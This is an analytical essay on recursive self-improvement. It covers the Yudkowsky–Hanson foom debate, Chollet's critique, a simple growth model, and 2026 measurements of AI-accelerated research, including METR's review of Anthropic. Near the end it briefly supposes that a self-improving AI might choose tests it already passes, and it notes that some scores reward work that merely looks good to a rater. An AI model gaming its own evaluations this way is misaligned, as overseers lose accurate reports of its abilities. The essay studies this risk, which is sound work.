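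### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argues roughly as follows:

1. According to Hanson, AI systems become capable mainly by accumulating knowledge and specialised parts, which many companies develop and share. The basic design, or architecture, matters less.
2. If that is right, discarding accumulated knowledge should make a program worse, and a single laboratory should not get far ahead of everyone else.
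3. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go, had a simpler design than its predecessor, and beat it. One laboratory built it.
4. A simple architecture can therefore beat accumulated content, and one project can gain a large lead.

Yudkowsky also notes that in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any of them, without any program improving its own code. He had based most of his case for foom on self-improvement. He thinks that if progress can be this fast without it, the case is stronger than he had claimed. He says he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

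Hanson expects AI progress to stay slow and limited to one field at a time, even after AI has whatever makes people generally capable. Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but replies that if Hanson were right, AlphaGo should not have advanced so quickly without it.

The claim about a large lead is the weakest part of the argument. Yudkowsky suggested that others could not easily build an AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. But by 2019, other developers had produced ELF OpenGo and KataGo. AlphaGo Zero's network design also came from image recognition, where research was open to everyone.

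### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered with an argument about breadth:

1. Foom requires one system to outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as wide as the world economy.
2. Computer science already has many simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at specific tasks in many fields.
3. These tools have not added up to anything close to human breadth, because most real problems need complicated combinations of them, and managing the complexity is the main difficulty.
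4. AlphaGo Zero is one more such tool, so it is little evidence either way.

Hanson agreed that architecture can matter a great deal within one simple tool. In a separate post about Go programs, he wrote that a firm can leap ahead with one invention, but a nation's economy grows steadily because it combines so many products that no single invention changes it much. He thinks a human-level AI would resemble a nation in its range of abilities, while a Go program resembles a single product.

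A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of tools with a simpler one, rather than just adding another tool. If this kept happening at higher levels, a broadly capable system might eventually need few parts. The strongest chess engine now combines a learned network with a large amount of chess-specific code, which gives Hanson some support. Language models give the objection more support, because a single design replaced separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions.

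### What each side would accept as evidence

Yudkowsky expected defenders of Hanson to reply that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything by playing itself, while the real world contains many facts that people took centuries to collect. He answered that people also took centuries to learn Go, although everything they needed was on the board. He argued that people absorb each other's knowledge quickly because of how their brains work, so an AI with a suitable architecture could do so too. He proposed writing down the opposite assumption, that AIs cannot absorb such knowledge quickly, and watching for evidence against it.

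Readers of his post tried to measure how efficiently AlphaGo Zero had learned. One estimated that people have played about five trillion games of Go, a million times as many as the program. Others objected that people learn more from studying problems and discussing positions than from playing many games. But the first reader also estimated that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, and AlphaGo Zero needed over a hundred times as many. It learned quickly because it could play quickly, an advantage that Tesauro had warned might not exist outside games.

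Hanson said he would be persuaded by a data set of software projects showing that some kinds of AI program have wider scope and make bigger single leaps than software usually does. He also said the best evidence about whether broad competence needs complexity is how complex broadly competent systems turn out to be. Yudkowsky named no finding that would change his mind, but by his own argument, slow progress in one field at a time, with parts from many companies, would have counted in Hanson's favour.

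### How language models bear on the dispute

Language models combine a simple design with an enormous amount of human writing. In comments under Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied the argument to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that an off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs without training for their particular tasks, and that it got much better when OpenAI made it bigger. That is close to what Yudkowsky would have predicted, and it happened across many kinds of task at once.

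Even the models that set their own problems depended on what they had learned from human writing, which supports Hanson's view. Another reader predicted this dependence in 2017, pointing out that nobody can work out facts about China without hearing or reading about it, and that the same would be true of a general AI.

Accumulated knowledge has therefore mattered as much as Hanson thought, but it has been too weak a barrier to support his argument. Although a model can't read knowledge that nobody has written down, it can take in more text within months than a person could read in many lifetimes, which is the evidence Yudkowsky wanted people to watch for.

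The record supports Hanson on the question of a large lead. A year after his first comment, Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of its competitors, which then overtook it. The results of his second test, the complexity of the finished systems, are mixed. The central network is still simple to describe, but companies add tools, checkers, specially prepared data and many separate training stages.

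Part of the dispute is about human evolution. Yudkowsky thinks people surpassed chimpanzees because the architecture of the brain improved. Hanson thinks this was a one-off gain that allowed culture to accumulate. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, moved towards Hanson's view after reading Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. In McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most kinds of intelligence test and do better only at learning from others. But learning from others also depends on the brain's architecture. If a small change in that architecture made all of human culture possible, a similar change in an AI might have an equally large effect, and the AI could learn from the culture that already exists.

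### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, argued against both claims in a November 2017 essay. He first addressed generality, arguing that any intelligence must specialise in some problems because mathematicians have shown that no method beats every other on average across all possible problems. He said a human brain specialises in human life and would be of little use in the body of an octopus.

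Chollet then argued that a mind's surroundings limit what it can do. A person with an exceptional brain who grew up without language or teachers would not become a scientist. Most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions. Developing AI took a whole civilisation, so he does not expect one AI, working alone, to design a much better one.

His third argument was that recursive self-improvement already exists and does not explode. His example was science, which produces instruments and methods that make more science possible. By his account, scientific progress has been roughly steady even though the number of researchers and the money spent have grown exponentially, because the easier discoveries come first and larger groups of researchers spend more of their time communicating.

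Yudkowsky replied the following month that the mathematical result averages over every conceivable world, including those with no regularities, while the real world has regularities that many tasks share. Human brains did not evolve to do physics or chemistry, but people learned both. He also thought science was a poor comparison because its discoveries do not improve scientists' brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would also improve the part of itself that does the research.

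The first reply convincingly rebuts the claim that broad intelligence is impossible, but it does not answer Chollet's argument about surroundings. DORA, for example, could not learn from self-play what people would do in Diplomacy. The argument about science is harder to settle by reasoning, because it depends on how quickly research becomes more difficult.

### When improvement feeds on itself

Economists have a simple way to express this. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

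growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The number λ sets how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. The constant c sets the overall pace. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Better software then amounts to more researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

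Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β). If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If λ is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 23% more time. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| λ, with β = 1 | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
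| 1.2 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 39 months | 15 years |

Six months is a realistic starting point. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report about a DeepMind essay, reports that the efficiency of training algorithms has risen three- to sixfold a year over the past decade, or doubled every five to eight months. During that time people did the research, and companies kept adding staff and computers, so this growth rate alone isn't enough to determine λ.

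In all three rows the AI improves itself and software becomes about a thousand times better, but only the top row is an explosion. In that row, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in less than four years, which is impossible, so something outside the formula must eventually slow the process.

### Estimates of the feedback

Researchers have estimated the ratio λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate, from the history of software. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI obtained about 0.8 for Stockfish and values above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and a colleague at the research group Forethought used a central estimate of about 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is consistent with either an explosion or a steady slowdown. These figures come from periods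 when people did the research, and automated researchers might face different obstacles.

One obstacle is the computing power needed for experiments. A researcher with a promising idea still has to train a network to test it, just as Stockfish contributors have to play thousands of games to test theirs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective research effort depends on the number of researchers to the power 0.6 and on computing to the power 0.4. If computing stays fixed, a λ of 1.2 falls to 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. Each doubling then takes 21% more time than the last instead of 13% less, so there is no explosion.

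Those who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. That works for small experiments, but the value of some ideas only becomes clear in networks as large as the best current ones, and those networks keep growing. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for missing computing power. They could do so easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that took the growing size of leading models into account. The evidence so far doesn't show which version is right.

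In practice, companies keep buying computers, which can sustain progress even if λ is small. But part of the feedback then depends on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

### What AI companies have measured

By 2026 AI was doing enough research for companies to measure its contribution. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because the figure measures the number of lines and not their quality.

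Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate what the figure implies for research. Code is only part of a researcher's job, so the increase in research output must be smaller. For example, if research output grew with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code would yield 2.8 times the research. Every economic model Kwa tried gave a factor above 2 if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the one about quality is doubtful, since language models can easily write more lines than a task needs.

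Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

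The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger gain would require the remaining work to speed up too. According to the same post, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still direct the work and set the priorities, including which questions to study. Many of the agents' successes on tasks of several hours also needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

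### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders could not check such claims until Anthropic opened some of its internal data to METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 11-week investigation, between August and October, that led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team studied benchmark results for released and unreleased models, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

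METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The estimates vary with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |
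| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance explained about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its former pace without that assistance. Most of the help came from AI working with people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's findings. He noted its conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions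 to model training on its own.

Employees reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a weaker model. If they were right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity would have only about doubled the models' progress. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or something else, such as waiting for experiments, offsets most of the gain.

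The estimates may be too high. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) judged a staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's known difficulty in answering such questions accurately. METR (2026) also ran its own survey of AI users, which asked about speed and value separately. A researcher who can make ten charts in the time one used to take works ten times as fast, but if only two of the charts are worth having, the value produced in that time only doubles.

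The assessment's largest weakness is that few people can check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal by saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis. His reasons are plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. METR did disclose the redactions and could publish its main conclusions freely.

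How close AI has come to doubling the pace of research also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of 2, but in the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. The difference is well within the margin of error of every estimate in the table.

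### A faster pace and an accelerating one

Even an exact doubling would not show that λ is greater than β. A laboratory that gave all its researchers a good assistant might work twice as fast from then on and never speed up again. Over the first year, it would look much like a laboratory at the start of an explosion. To tell the two apart, METR would have to find that the pace kept rising from one period to the next.

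There are some signs of this. AI's share of the acceleration grew during the year, and METR saw no significant bottleneck in computing, data or ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But the team's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final view. The data also cover only one year at one company, which is limited evidence about trends.

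The index adds another uncertainty because its designers chose the scale, and ten points near the top may not represent as much progress as ten points lower down. If they represent less, the index could rise faster and faster while progress stays constant.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam accepts that AI is useful in research but disputes that it is close to taking over. He uses data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on tasks that their staff gave to AI agents. At Google, the agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person around nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length was 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's task length grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks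 implied.

Part of the gap arises because benchmark times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold speedup applied to every task, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3. It probably doesn't, so a real difference remains, and the most likely explanation is messy work with unclear goals.

Naam's figures are compatible with OpenAI's claim about a research intern, because a system can complete some tasks that would take a person days and still fail too often for anyone to rely on it for an hour. The figures are also compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant that fails often can still save time if its mistakes are quick to spot. They are harder to reconcile with full automation within a year, since a research project has many steps and nobody would be there to catch the failures.

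Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's faster pace to catching up with competitors, which would fit the lower estimate of 1.4 in the analysis with other companies' models. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only the growth of training compute, because spending also covers staff, data and experiments.

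### What score "better AI" could have

All these measurements concern the speed of AI research, and most rely on tasks with clear answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a self-improving system would become general. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), the DeepMind essay mentioned above, does not settle this either, because it is about how AI that already has human-level abilities in most fields might go further. Recursive self-improvement is only one of the four routes it describes, along with larger models with more data, new kinds of AI, and the coordination of many agents.

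Genewein expects the cost of AI work to fall so far that a task requiring a billion dollars of computing today might cost $1,000 in ten years. According to *Что будет после AGI*, he thinks running far more agents at higher speed could be enough for some forms of superintelligence, but would not guarantee every ability. Current models are weak at learning continuously and forming new concepts, and researchers disagree about whether existing designs can overcome this. If a system lacks an ability, a million copies of it may lack that ability too, unless some of them discover how to build a system that has it.

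The essay gives AlphaZero as an example of a system that improves through data from its own experience. It also warns, as Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* reports, that self-improvement can stall where the methods of evaluation are unreliable. AlphaZero had the result of each game. An AI that tries to build a better AI needs something in its place, and each candidate favours certain abilities:

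| Score | What it rewards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of unseen text | Knowledge and skills that people have written about | Skills nobody describes, and facts nobody knows |
| Average over many tests | Abilities with answers that are easy to check | Long, unclear tasks and anything outside the tests |
| Speed of AI research | Coding, experiments and training methods | Abilities that AI research does not need |
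| Ratings by people or models | Work that looks good to the rater | Good work that the rater does not understand |
| Results in the world | Whatever brings the result about | Harm that the chosen result leaves out |

Suppose an AI changes its training method, and its successor rises from 60 to 80 in coding and from 70 to 80 in mathematics, but falls from 50 to 40 in both negotiation and teaching. The average score rises by 15 points across the first two tests but by only 2.5 across all four. If the AI measures only coding and mathematics, it would keep the change and build on it, and the loss could grow unnoticed over many rounds. Such losses do occur: SIMA 2 scored lower in mathematics after training on games.

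Predicting text is the best candidate for a general score, because human writing covers so many subjects. An AI that found a way to learn twice as much from the same text would probably improve its successor in most of them. Better code can lead to wider ability in this way, which resembles how language models have become general so far. But, as Silver and Sutton argue, imitating human data does not take an AI beyond what people know.

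Chen and colleagues find a related gap in research on self-improving systems, which still depends on people to choose its direction. They distinguish checking whether a result is right, which better evaluators could help with, from deciding what is worth evaluating, which better evaluators would not settle. Eurisko depended on Lenat for much the same judgement. A self-improving AI could write its own tests, but it would need some reason to prefer one set to another, and if it were free to choose, it might pick tests that it already does well on.

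The best argument that a narrow loop would lead to generality is that an AI that excelled only at AI research could build other systems for other tasks, as DiscoRL's one learning rule trained separate networks for many games. A reader of Hanson's reply made a similar point, that anyone with a computer can run a different program for each job. The AI's systems would together cover a wide range of tasks, although none would alone. The AI would then have assembled Hanson's complicated combination of tools, perhaps much faster than a market of companies could.

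This would remove the shortage of skilled programmers and researchers, which is a large part of why such combinations are slow to build. Each new system would still need examples, a simulator or some other way to practise, and a way to score its performance on its task. For a new board game, an automated researcher could write all of these in minutes. For a drug meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years, it could design the model and analyse the data just as quickly, and perhaps find early signs that predict the result. It would still have to wait years for patients' outcomes to show whether those signs were reliable.
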